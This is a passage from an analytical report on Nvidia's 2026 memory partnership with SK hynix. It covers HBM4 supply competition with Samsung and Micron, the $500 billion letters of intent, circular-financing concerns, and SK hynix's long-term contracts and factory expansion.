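HBM4 took at least 15 months to go from first samples to volume production. If simulation took 10 percent of that time (an illustrative figure), a 30-fold speed-up in simulation would shorten the project to about 13.6 months. A 10,000-fold speed-up would save only another day and a half. Beyond a certain point, SK hynix would gain much more from avoiding a failed round of samples than from a faster simulator.

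Higher yield is the most plausible way to get extra memory before the next factories open. As a hypothetical example, if better settings raised yield from 70 to 77 percent, SK hynix would get 10 percent more working parts from the same wafers. Neither company has published any gain in yield, output or development time from this software. The available evidence supports the claim that the software speeds up research, but does not yet establish that Nvidia will get more memory as a result.

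Nvidia earns money from the arrangement, although the companies have not disclosed what SK hynix pays. Nvidia also sells the same tools to SK hynix's competitors. Samsung announced its own 50,000-GPU AI factory on the same day as SK Group, and both Samsung and TSMC have factory twins built on Omniverse (Buntz, 2026, *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin*). Any lasting advantage for SK hynix would therefore have to come from its own data and the models it trains on that data.

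The two companies also did some joint engineering, with Nvidia's Yiyi Wang contributing to SK hynix's etching project. But Wang also co-wrote the flash memory paper with Samsung, so this kind of help isn't exclusive to SK hynix either.

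## Samsung and Micron as rival suppliers

Nvidia still had other sources of memory after the June partnership with SK hynix. The week before, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Huang had confirmed that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron could all supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin. On June 8, a few hours after his public briefing with Chey, Huang met privately with Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip business, at a Seoul hotel.

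### Samsung's talks with Nvidia

Jun told reporters afterward that he and Huang had discussed HBM supply, foundry work and joint development of future memory, according to 임 (2026), in *삼성, 엔비디아와 HBM5·파운드리 협력 논의*. Samsung was therefore also discussing codevelopment, the main clause of SK hynix's agreement, the same day. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reports that Samsung would focus in 2026 on supplying HBM4 and SOCAMM2, the low-power module for Vera CPUs, with plans for HBM4E and HBM5 in later years. Asked about Huang's remark that SK hynix was Nvidia's largest memory partner, Jun said Samsung would prove itself through results. Neither company announced a signed contract.

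Samsung can offer Nvidia more than DRAM. It also runs a foundry, where Jun was hoping to manufacture the Groq LP40, a future Nvidia chip for running AI models, which would take work from TSMC. *Samsung's NVIDIA partnership deepens with next-gen NAND shipments* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in July that Samsung was also sending Nvidia more flash memory. Nvidia therefore has reasons largely unrelated to HBM to keep Samsung content.

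Later in June, Samsung's managers reviewed their HBM plans for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google. Samsung said it was pursuing long-term contracts because customers had asked for them, and that it had already signed some (*Samsung Sharpens HBM Strategy, Seeks Long-Term AI Customer Deals* (2026)).

### Who was ready with HBM4

Samsung began shipping HBM4 in volume in February 2026. Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory products, said in an interview published in June that Micron's HBM4 was also in volume production (Cutress (2026), in *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory*). SK hynix dates its volume production to the third quarter. By the companies' own accounts, SK hynix, Nvidia's largest memory partner, was the last of the three to reach volume production, although they may not all define its start in the same way.

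To catch up, Samsung took the risk of making its HBM4 with a DRAM process one generation newer than the one its rivals used at first (박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). A newer process fits more data into the same area and saves power, but yield is harder to stabilize because the factory has less experience with it. Samsung's stacks run reliably at 11.7 Gb/s per pin. Samsung also saves money by making the base die in-house, as SK hynix's TSMC-made die costs roughly 30 percent more to manufacture, according to Tech Times. By June 23, Samsung had become the first maker to pass $1 billion in HBM4 revenue (조 (2026), in *삼성전자, HBM4 매출 '10억불 고지' 선점...엔비디아 점유율 확대*).

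SK hynix had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals, according to a June analysis by TrendForce. The problem delayed qualification and pushed full volume production into the third quarter, so SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM (권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

That is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement the same month that all three makers had clearance. He may have meant that Nvidia had accepted each maker as a supplier while some tests were still going on. SK hynix said in October that shipments were on the agreed schedule, but there could still have been a delay if customers had agreed to a later schedule.

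### What each company has agreed

Samsung and Micron have not published a contract with Nvidia that sets a volume or a price, and neither has SK hynix. All three have disclosed more about their long-term contracts with customers as a group:

| | Announced with Nvidia | Long-term contracts with all customers |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Technology partnership in June, letter of intent in July | 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of 2027–2028 capacity. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and deposits back the orders (October) |
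| Samsung | Talks on HBM4E, HBM5 and foundry work in June | Five data center customers, for five years, extended by a year every year. Customers prepay about 25 percent, and Samsung wants such contracts to cover 60–70 percent of memory capacity (July) |
| Micron | Clearance to supply HBM4 in June | Agreements worth $100 billion (June) |

The SK hynix terms come from 권 and 박. The Samsung terms come from *삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지"…5대 빅테크와 5년 계약* (권, 2026), and the Micron total comes from *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

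Samsung did not name its five customers. They are probably the big cloud companies, which run far larger data centers than Nvidia does. Samsung was also close to finishing contracts with five more AI customers, and Nvidia could be one of those. By October, five-year contracts reportedly covered 70 percent of Samsung's general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*). If that is right, Nvidia almost certainly has one of these contracts, because otherwise Samsung would have no HBM left to sell to the largest HBM buyer.

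Nvidia's accounts show that its supply commitments more than doubled in the quarter that ended in July, mainly because of memory. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) attributes the commitments mostly to what appear to be long-term contracts with all three memory makers. That is the reporter's inference, since Nvidia did not break the total down by supplier.

The largest deal Samsung announced by name in July was with Broadcom, which designs AI chips for Google and Meta that compete with Nvidia's. Under a memorandum of understanding, the two companies plan more than $200 billion of business in memory and foundry work by 2030, including HBM for Broadcom's next AI processors (박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력*). They signed the memorandum at a San Francisco summit that Nvidia hosted. Nvidia is free to buy HBM from SK hynix's rivals, but they can also sell their scarce supply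 to Nvidia's competitors.

### Market shares in 2026

The published figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a single series:

| Source | Period | Measure | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | First quarter 2026 | HBM revenue | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Counterpoint | Second quarter 2026 | HBM revenue | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Analysts cited by The Next Web | June 2026 | HBM4 volume for Vera Rubin | 60–70% | 25–30% | The rest |
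| Bernstein | Third quarter 2026 | HBM revenue, estimated | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion | Not given |
| UBS | 2027 | HBM bits shipped, forecast | 39% | 41% | Not given |

Samsung recovered quickly, according to Counterpoint's figures. In the second quarter of 2025, it had a 15 percent share and SK hynix had 64 percent. A year later, the gap had shrunk from 49 percentage points to 17.

Bernstein's estimate, published in October, would mean that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix for the first time in the current HBM boom. The bank inferred each company's revenue from South Korean export statistics. It used exports from South Chungcheong, where Samsung packages its HBM, and from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, where SK hynix has its factories.

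Exports from the SK hynix regions nearly doubled between August and September, so the result is sensitive to timing. If SK hynix recorded some sales a few weeks before or after the goods left the country, part of its revenue would fall in a different quarter from the exports. Bernstein also found that the export value per kilogram was about four times as high for Samsung in September. It took this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive, but the difference does not mean that Samsung charged four times as much for its HBM.

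A bigger problem is that the two sources disagree about the second quarter. Bernstein estimated that HBM revenue grew 33 percent at Samsung and 11 percent at SK hynix from the second quarter to the third, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Counterpoint put SK hynix's second-quarter sales 50 percent higher than Samsung's. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares gives 33 × 1.33 = 44 for Samsung and 50 × 1.11 = 56 for SK hynix, so SK hynix would still have been about 25 percent ahead in the third quarter. Both sources show Samsung gaining fast, but whether it has passed SK hynix depends on whose second-quarter figures are right.

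SK hynix did not disclose its HBM revenue on its October 28 earnings call, which would have settled the question. 권 and 박 report that the company instead discussed production, saying that its yields were among the best in the industry and that its new M15X factory in Cheongju would reach full capacity by the end of the year. These remarks give some indication of the fourth quarter but neither confirm nor refute Bernstein's estimate for the third.

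Leading in HBM was also worth less than it had been a year or two earlier. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports TrendForce's figures for total DRAM revenue in the third quarter, which were $72.8 billion for Samsung, $55.3 billion for SK hynix and $39.8 billion for Micron. If Bernstein is right, HBM made up only about 12 percent of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14 percent of SK hynix's. SK hynix's DRAM revenue grew the fastest of the three, rising by nearly $17 billion in the quarter, and HBM would account for less than $1 billion of that increase. By moving capacity to ordinary DRAM while HBM4 was late, SK hynix may have lost HBM market share without losing much money.

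### Why Nvidia wants one partner and three suppliers

The June estimates put Micron's share of the HBM4 for Vera Rubin at 15 percent at most. Nvidia can't ship a Rubin GPU without its full set of stacks, and the other two makers have little to spare. If Micron's share is 10 percent, Nvidia would ship one-tenth fewer Rubin GPUs without it. Each GPU sells for far more than its memory costs, so extensive testing is worthwhile for Nvidia even with its smallest supplier.

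Having several suppliers also protects Nvidia when one is late. If SK hynix had been the only qualified maker, its signal problem would have delayed all of Vera Rubin. But the protection is only partial. If Nvidia was counting on SK hynix for 60 percent of its HBM4, Samsung and Micron could not have replaced that within a few months, because they would have needed wafers and stacking equipment that were already in use.

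Having three suppliers currently gives Nvidia little bargaining power on price, though it normally would. SK hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and a threat to switch isn't credible if the rival is sold out too. Nvidia would regain this bargaining power when enough new factories open, provided it has kept Samsung and Micron qualified.

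Nvidia has to test every part from every maker. With three makers, the four kinds of stack it has considered for Rubin Ultra could mean twelve parts to qualify.

Nvidia may also have to give up some speed so that any maker's memory can go into the same GPU. At 11.7 Gb/s per pin, a Samsung stack delivers 2,995 GB/s (2,048 × 11.7 / 8). Eight stacks would give a GPU 24 TB/s, a quarter more than the 19.2 TB/s Nvidia now specifies.

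Someone has to start engineering the next memory years before Nvidia can order it. A close partner helps with this different problem, but may not be the only kind of supplier that can. Vaidyanathan told Cutress that Micron also begins by talking to customers early about what they want. He described the JEDEC standard as a common platform that still leaves room for innovation. Micron's HBM4 fully meets the standard but runs faster than it requires, because customers asked for more speed.

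Nvidia could work most closely with SK hynix on new ideas and still buy standard or near-standard parts from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. This arrangement suits Nvidia very well, but SK hynix benefits only if the joint work produces something its rivals can't soon copy.

### A lasting advantage, or one contract among several?

In June, The Next Web argued that the partnership gave SK hynix a structural edge and made its position more durable. 박, in iNews24, described the partnership as part of the memory industry's wider move to long-term contracts.

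On supply, events through November fit the second view better. Samsung and Micron signed large long-term contracts of their own, and SK hynix's share of HBM revenue was already falling when it announced the partnership. UBS expects SK hynix to ship 39 percent of all HBM in 2027, two points less than Samsung. That gap is too small to mean much, but the 39 percent is hard to reconcile with analysts' June estimates that SK hynix would supply 60 to 70 percent of Vera Rubin's HBM4. If Nvidia accounts for 60 percent of HBM demand and SK hynix supplies 60 percent of that, Nvidia's orders alone give SK hynix 36 percent of the market. For its total to be only 39 percent, SK hynix would have to supply less than a tenth of what everyone else buys. UBS probably expects Nvidia to spread its orders more evenly than the June estimates suggested.

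None of this shows that the partnership failed. The companies had designed HBM4 long before the announcement, and Counterpoint's second-quarter data end only about three weeks after it. Nvidia also changed its production schedule for Rubin, which shifts the timing of every supplier's sales. Of the three suppliers, only SK hynix has announced a long-term memory partnership that names Nvidia.

The better test is custom memory for Rubin Ultra, and the early signs are not especially good for SK hynix. *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* (Shaik, 2026) reported in August that all three makers were competing to supply NVHBM, a custom version of HBM for that GPU, and that Samsung was ahead. The article appeared on SamMobile, a news site devoted to Samsung, so it may be biased about who is ahead. The competition matters more than Samsung's reported lead. If Nvidia is inviting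 all three makers to supply its custom HBM, then it wants memory designed for its own processors, as the codevelopment clause suggests, but does not intend to depend on SK hynix for it.

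## The July 2026 letters of intent worth more than $500 billion

At an AI summit in San Francisco on July 24, 2026, SK Group and Nvidia announced plans for a partnership worth more than $500 billion. South Korea's president was meeting the heads of American AI companies there. The two sides signed letters of intent for two projects, which Nvidia (2026) described in the joint press release. SK Telecom would build an AI factory of up to 2 gigawatts (GW) in South Korea using Nvidia's computers, and SK hynix and Nvidia would enter a long-term partnership on memory.

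### SK Telecom's AI factory

Two gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The AI factory would run Vera Rubin systems containing SK hynix's HBM4. The companies plan to open the first site in 2027 and the rest in phases, according to *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026).

They did not say how many GPUs it would hold, but a smaller project allows a rough estimate. Nvidia's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* puts a 200-megawatt data center owned by Naver, the Korean internet company, at roughly 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. At that ratio, 2 GW would power about a million GPUs, 20 times the 50,000 in the AI factory SK Group announced in October 2025. Part of the July plan was not new, since SK Telecom had already announced a gigawatt-scale AI cloud in June.

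SK Telecom would also get priority when Nvidia allocates Vera Rubin systems, according to a government briefing reported in *SK 7500억불·삼성 2000억불…빅테크와 9500억불 반도체 잭팟* (최, 2026). That priority is valuable while Nvidia can't make enough of them. SK's memory and Nvidia's GPUs are both scarce, and each company wants what the other makes, so each may be getting priority for the other's products.

Nvidia also agreed to support the construction, but the companies did not explain how. The support could be engineering help or money. Nvidia is investing $1 billion in Naver, which will use Nvidia's GPUs.

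### What July added on memory

| | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | The agreement "supports supply" | Nvidia can "secure a stable supply" |
| Codevelopment | Memory for Vera Rubin, Vera CPUs, RTX Spark PCs and Jetson Thor | "Next-generation AI memory solutions, including HBM" |
| Length | At least two years, according to Huang | "Long-term" in the release, five years according to South Korea's government |
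| Value | None given | Part of more than $500 billion |

July's wording on supply is firmer than June's. As 郑 (2026) notes in *英伟达与韩国SK集团达成5000亿美元合作*, securing memory was already one aim of the June agreement, along with coping with long development cycles and heavy capital spending. In July, the companies claimed secure memory supply as the main benefit for Nvidia and called the new partnership a "follow-up measure to solidify" the earlier one. The stated benefit for SK hynix was a chance to "expand the foundation for growth", which is much weaker than a promise by Nvidia to buy a certain amount.

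The companies said little new about codevelopment in July. They named HBM, which they had not done in June, but replaced the list of products with broad uses such as training language models and running robots. They gave no new part, design task or date.

### What the letters bind the companies to

Whether a letter of intent is binding depends on its wording, not its title. Most leave price and volume to a later contract and bind the parties only on side matters, such as confidentiality or a temporary ban on negotiating with others. SK Group and Nvidia haven't published their letters, so some clauses may be binding. But in the release's legal notice, SK hynix warns readers not to rely on any part of the release in connection with "any contract, commitment, or investment decision."

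South Korea's government used much stronger language. The day before the summit, the presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, told foreign reporters to expect new long-term memory contracts (이 (2026), *김용범 “삼성·SK하이닉스, 美 빅테크와 새 메모리 장기 계약 발표할 것*). At a briefing afterward, he said that "cooperation" here meant a kind of long-term purchase contract, and that Korean companies had in effect secured firm advance orders (송 (2026), *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*). The government had organized the summit and had an obvious interest in making its results sound firm.

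Micron's contracts are an example of firm orders in this industry. They set upper and lower limits on price, require money up front, and make customers pay even if they don't take the memory. Micron had signed 16 by the end of July, and 14 of them had a combined minimum value of about $100 billion. Customers had paid $18 billion in cash deposits, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026). SK Group and Nvidia announced a total five times as large, but didn't mention a minimum purchase, a price limit or a deposit.

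Some of the memory plan may have become binding since then, through SK hynix's long-term contracts or the 2027 HBM terms it had settled by October. But SK hynix did not name the customers, so neither shows that a final contract with Nvidia has replaced the letter. SK Telecom's AI factory would need separate contracts for computers, power and construction.

### Where the $500 billion would go

The companies did not break the total down between memory and data centers, as Converge Digest's *SK Group and NVIDIA Outline $500B-Plus AI Initiative* points out. They also did not give volumes or prices. *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* (Shilov, 2026) likewise notes that there were "little to no details."

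Giving the government's account, Kim Yong-beom said that SK would supply $750 billion of advanced memory to Nvidia and other large technology companies over five years. 이데일리's *SK, 엔비디아 등과 1100조원 AI 메모리·팩토리 동맹* (2026) breaks this down into more than $500 billion with Nvidia and $250 billion with Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The five-year period probably applies to the whole package, but the $750 billion can't all be for memory. South Korea's science ministry listed the Nvidia deal as memory purchases plus up to 2 GW of data centers, according to 서 (2026), in *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력*, and SK Telecom's agreement with Anthropic also concerns a data center.

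Naver's project allows a rough estimate of the data center part. Naver announced a $10 billion AI factory expansion, with $1 billion from Nvidia and up to $9 billion from the investment company Brookfield. If all of that pays for the 200-megawatt site, the cost is $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia wrote that the site would be more than three times the size planned in June. If the $10 billion covers only the added two-thirds, about 133 megawatts, the cost is $75 billion per gigawatt.

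| Cost per GW | AI factory of 2 GW | Left over from $500 billion | Left over per year, for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion | $80 billion |
| $75 billion | $150 billion | $350 billion | $70 billion |

This estimate could be far off. Neither Nvidia nor the ministry tied the $10 billion to that one site. If the $10 billion also pays for other sites, the cost per gigawatt is lower, and if Naver is adding its own money, the cost is higher. SK Telecom may also build less than the full 2 GW. Even so, the data center would have to cost $125 billion per gigawatt to account for half the total, so most of the $500 billion is probably memory.

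To buy $70–80 billion of memory a year from SK hynix, Nvidia would have to roughly quadruple its purchases, which were at most about $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $20 billion. SK hynix's total DRAM revenue reached $55.3 billion in the third quarter, and at that pace $70–80 billion would be about a third of a year's DRAM sales. That is a high share for one customer, but it is possible if Nvidia keeps growing and memory stays expensive.

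According to 박, the parties to five-year memory contracts usually renegotiate prices every year or half-year, so a total in dollars depends on forecast prices as well as planned volumes. If the average price turned out to be half what SK Group and Nvidia had assumed, the same memory would be worth $175–200 billion.

Nvidia's accounts give another reason to doubt that the $500 billion consists of firm orders. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia disclosed supply commitments of $279 billion to all its suppliers combined. A firm order for $350–400 billion of memory from SK hynix alone would exceed that total. Nvidia might leave out purchases whose price isn't fixed yet, so a binding contract for volume is still possible, but the dollar amount in the July announcement is mostly an expectation.

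### The circular-financing objection

Nvidia would buy memory from SK hynix, and SK hynix's sister company would buy computers from Nvidia. Critics call deals like this circular financing, because the money can come back to the company that spent it while each company reports higher sales.

The circular spending could involve more than two companies. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has agreed to work with SK Telecom on a gigawatt-scale data center in South Korea. Neither has said whether that project is part of the 2 GW. If it is, Nvidia's investment could help Anthropic pay rent to SK Telecom, which would use the rent to pay for Nvidia's computers, and Nvidia would spend some of that money on SK hynix's memory. Each sale would look like evidence of demand, and SK hynix might build factories to meet it. The arrangement could continue for a while with few outside customers.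 When Nvidia stopped investing, orders for computers and memory would fall together, leaving SK hynix with more factories than it needed.

Nvidia supports its customers on a large enough scale that this is worth taking seriously. According to Gerut, Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and could owe up to $108.5 billion on guarantees. Most of the guarantees support a campus in Ohio that will hold Nvidia computers for OpenAI. In July, after reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion there, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default rose from about $40,000 to $82,000. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial wrote that investors took the smaller final figure as a sign of weaker demand, when they could have been reassured by the lower risk.

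Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, answered the objection on the August earnings call. She said that usage at AI labs was growing fast and that their growth was limited by a lack of computing power, not by customer demand. She said the labs would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year, and that if one of them cut its plans, Nvidia could sell the computers to someone else. She also said that outside lenders judge every deal on its merits and that Nvidia makes no loans.

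Part of this reply is convincing. Nvidia expects revenue of nearly $700 billion in that year, and a quarter of that is about $175 billion. Even if the labs spent all of Nvidia's $50 billion on its products, they would have to find most of the money elsewhere. The point about lenders is weaker. When Nvidia guarantees payment for part of a data center's capacity, the lender is partly judging Nvidia's credit and may approve a project it would otherwise have refused. Selling the computers to someone else would also be hard in a general slump, when other customers would be cutting back too.

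### When two-way trade inflates demand

Suppose SK Telecom pays Nvidia $10 billion for computers. To build them, Nvidia buys $2 billion of memory from SK hynix. SK Telecom spends another $3 billion on buildings and power, so it needs $13 billion in rent to break even. (All these numbers are made up for the example.)

| | Rent paid to SK Telecom | Part that came from Nvidia | Outside money | Outside money minus costs |
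|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters use their own money | $15 billion | $0 | $15 billion | +$2 billion |
| Nvidia funds some renters | $15 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$4 billion |
| Few renters come | $5 billion | $0 | $5 billion | −$8 billion |

Nvidia and SK hynix report the same $12 billion of combined sales in every case. If renters pay with their own money, the demand is real even though Nvidia and SK Group buy from each other. The $2 billion of memory is counted in both companies' sales, but in every supply chain the supplier's sales are also included in the price of the finished product.

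When Nvidia funds some of the renters, SK Telecom's accounts look just as healthy, with a $2 billion profit. But outside customers have paid $4 billion less than the cost of the computing, so the sales overstate outside demand at that price. The funding could still be a good investment for Nvidia. It receives shares for its $6 billion, and if the renters later earn enough to pay for themselves, it will only have funded demand that would have come anyway, but earlier. If few renters come, SK Telecom takes the loss. Nvidia and SK hynix have already been paid, but their next orders shrink.

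Two-way trade can also inflate sales if both sides overpay. If Nvidia overpaid SK hynix by $1 billion and SK Telecom overpaid Nvidia by $1 billion, combined sales would rise by $2 billion with no extra chips made. The companies have not published prices that would rule this out, but SK hynix has little reason to take part because it can already sell everything it makes at very high prices. SK hynix and SK Telecom are also separate listed companies, so SK hynix's gains on memory would not compensate SK Telecom's shareholders for overpaying for computers.

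Little of the money in the July plan would circulate directly between SK and Nvidia. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, or 2,304 gigabits. At the 2025 estimate of $1.47 per gigabit, that memory costs about $3,400, so a million GPUs would need $3.4 billion of HBM. Even ten times that amount, to allow for higher prices and the low-power memory in the Vera CPUs, would be less than a tenth of the $350–400 billion left for memory. The rest would go into machines for other customers. SK Telecom's $100–150 billion, spread over five years, is $20–30 billion a year. That is 3 to 4 percent of the revenue Nvidia expects next fiscal year, and some of it would pay for buildings and power.

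Lasting demand for SK hynix's memory thus depends mainly on Nvidia's other customers, especially the large cloud companies. Jim Handy, who runs the research firm Objective Analysis, warned in a November interview that memory prices could return to 2024 levels if those companies cut their AI spending (Lee, 2026, *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*). SK hynix's shares had fallen about 34 percent in the previous three months. The July plan would leave SK Group more exposed to such a cut, because the price of SK hynix's memory and the rent on SK Telecom's computers would probably fall at the same time.

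## SK hynix's long-term contracts and new factories

SK hynix's long-term agreements (LTAs) would be its main protection if the big cloud companies cut their spending on AI. These multiyear contracts have begun to replace quarterly ones. The company described them on October 28, 2026, when it reported its third-quarter results. It also announced much higher spending on factories, whose output will need buyers for many years.

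### What SK hynix disclosed

SK hynix's long-term contracts with 14 customers usually run for five years and cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and deposits back the orders. According to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, the terms vary by customer and product. SK hynix did not disclose the price ranges or the size of the deposits. It was already discussing longer contracts with some customers.

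The company also said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. That claim included both signed contracts and volume still under negotiation, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026). SK hynix gave the contracts' share of capacity only for 2027 and 2028, so the claim about 2029 may rest largely on negotiations. It plans to keep the contracted share at about the same level in later years and use the rest of its capacity flexibly. It considers the negotiated orders very likely because customers have specific purchase plans, but customers can change those plans without losing a deposit.

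Customers asked for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix could supply, but these requests may also exaggerate demand. A buyer that needs 100 units and expects each of the three makers to deliver only half of what it requests might ask each for 67, so the makers together would see demand for about 200. Buyers did something similar during the pandemic. Deposits make inflated requests expensive, but SK hynix did not disclose how much of the requested volume was covered by deposits.

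SK hynix did not name any of the 14 customers. Several accounts of its results, including those by 권 and 董, say that the 14 include cloud service providers. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, describes all 14 as cloud service providers, which would exclude Nvidia, but Nam probably shortened the company's wording. Nvidia could well be one of the 14, but it could also be buying its HBM under separate yearly terms.

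### How a price range and a deposit work

In a hypothetical contract, a customer agrees to a price range of 80 to 120 per unit and pays a deposit of 20 per unit. If the customer takes the memory, SK hynix deducts the deposit from the price. If it doesn't, SK hynix keeps the deposit but has no other claim.

| Market price | Cost of keeping the contract | Cost of walking away and buying on the market | Cheaper choice |
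|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 220 | Keep the contract |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | Keep the contract |
| 70 | 80 | 90 | Keep the contract |
| 50 | 80 | 70 | Walk away |

At a market price of 200, the customer pays the maximum of 120, and SK hynix gives up 80 that it could have earned elsewhere. At 70, the customer pays the minimum of 80. That is 10 more than the market price, but walking away would mean losing the deposit of 20 as well as paying 70 for other memory. At 50, losing the deposit and buying elsewhere costs only 70, so the customer saves 10 by walking away. In general, it is cheaper to walk away when

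market price < minimum price − deposit

which in this example means below 60. The contract therefore protects SK hynix well in a mild downturn and less well in a severe one.

The example assumes that the customer still needs memory. If it has canceled a data center, it could buy the units for 80 each and resell them, and the threshold would still be 60. But a customer that can't resell them loses 80 per unit by keeping the contract and only 20 by leaving, so it would leave at any market price. This is a particular problem for custom HBM, because few other companies could use it. Codevelopment therefore makes a canceled order more expensive for SK hynix.

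A larger deposit would help. The deposit in the example is 25 percent of the minimum price, while Micron's $18 billion of cash deposits is roughly 18 percent of the minimum value it has disclosed for its contracts. Micron also requires customers to pay for memory they don't take. Under that rule, the customer in the example would owe 80 either way and would have no reason to leave, as long as the memory maker enforced the contract. SK hynix has not disclosed whether its contracts include such a clause. Even without one, customers may hesitate to leave because they would want SK hynix's memory in the next shortage.

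### HBM prices for 2027

The June agreement probably did not fix Nvidia's HBM prices for 2027 or later years, because SK hynix announced only in October that it had settled 2027 prices with its major customers. However, SK hynix may have settled with Nvidia months earlier and waited for the other customers before announcing it. The June agreement could also have set a price range or formula and left the companies to work out each year's price.

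Comments by SK hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, make a fixed June price less likely. He said the 2027 terms fully reflected HBM4's higher value and would significantly narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, 박 reports. Since better HBM terms would narrow the gap, ordinary DRAM must have been more profitable. SK hynix's average DRAM price had risen by 25 to 30 percent in the third quarter, after a similar rise in the second. SK hynix would have had little reason to be pleased with a price fixed in early June, which would have looked low by October.

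If this is right, the June agreement gave Nvidia better access to memory but not much protection from rising prices.

### M15X, Yongin and M17

SK hynix is building both chip factories and packaging plants, which stack and assemble finished dies. Most of the dates below come from its July prospectus:

| Site | Purpose | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, especially HBM | Clean room opened in October 2025, production began in early 2026, full capacity by the end of 2026 |
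| First Yongin factory | Memory chips | Construction began in February 2025, first clean room due in the first quarter of 2027 |
| M17, Cheongju | Memory chips | Faster construction of the building, clean rooms to open in stages |
| P&T7, Cheongju | Advanced packaging | Completion by the end of 2027 |
| Indiana, United States | Advanced packaging | Operations to begin in the second half of 2028 |

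M15X is the most important new factory for HBM4 in the near term. SK hynix expected to ship around 25 percent more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, as M15X's output rose and other lines moved to a newer manufacturing process. The first Yongin factory is a larger addition but will take longer. Jing Jie Yu, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, estimated in the firm's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade’s Hottest Corner* (2026) that it would raise the company's capacity by about 60 percent by 2030. To keep half of its capacity under contract, SK hynix would have to sign contracts for more volume as the factory grew.

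SK hynix's capital spending was 8.3 trillion won in 2023, 15.9 trillion in 2024 and 27.5 trillion in 2025. It spent 7.7 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. The company promised a substantial increase in 2027 over 2026 but gave no figure. 虎嗅网's *内存厂还会有周期吗？* (2026) mentions a much larger investment plan of 1,100 trillion won. That would take 40 years to spend at the 2025 rate, so it is better treated as a long-term ambition than as a budget.

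SK hynix can afford much of this. At the end of September, its cash exceeded its debt by 98.7 trillion won, more than three times its capital spending for all of 2025. It also raised about $26.5 billion from its US share sale in July. But it plans to return around 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks, so not all of the cash is available for factories.

To limit the risk of building too much, SK hynix will put up the frames of the Yongin and M17 factories sooner than planned but open their clean rooms, the filtered halls where machines process wafers, in stages. It will then install machines and raise production only as demand requires, 권 and 박 report. 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, adds that the company will also consider profitability when deciding how much to invest and when.

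Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory's frame costs 10 trillion won and each of its four clean rooms costs 20 trillion with equipment. The complete factory would cost 90 trillion. If demand weakened after the first clean room opened, SK hynix could stop after spending 30 trillion. If demand stayed strong, it could start on the next clean room immediately instead of waiting years for a new building.

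This approach has limits. SK hynix must order machines well before it uses them, so even with an empty building ready, it has to guess future demand. Once the machines are installed, it will have the usual reason to keep them running even when prices are low. The first Yongin clean room is due only months after the October call, so the company can realistically slow down only the later stages. If it did so while Samsung and Micron kept expanding, it could lose customers without doing much to support prices.

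Nvidia, by contrast, would benefit if SK hynix equipped every clean room early, since the extra capacity would increase supply and lower prices. But because SK hynix can choose when to equip them, Nvidia can't count on all of the planned capacity unless it has a contract for it.

### The case that contracts have ended the cycle

SK hynix's results have changed extraordinarily quickly. The annual and first-quarter operating profits below follow from the prospectus, as revenue minus the cost of sales, administration and research:

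| Period | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32.8 | −7.7 | −24% |
| 2024 | 66.2 | 23.5 | 35% |
| 2025 | 97.1 | 47.2 | 49% |
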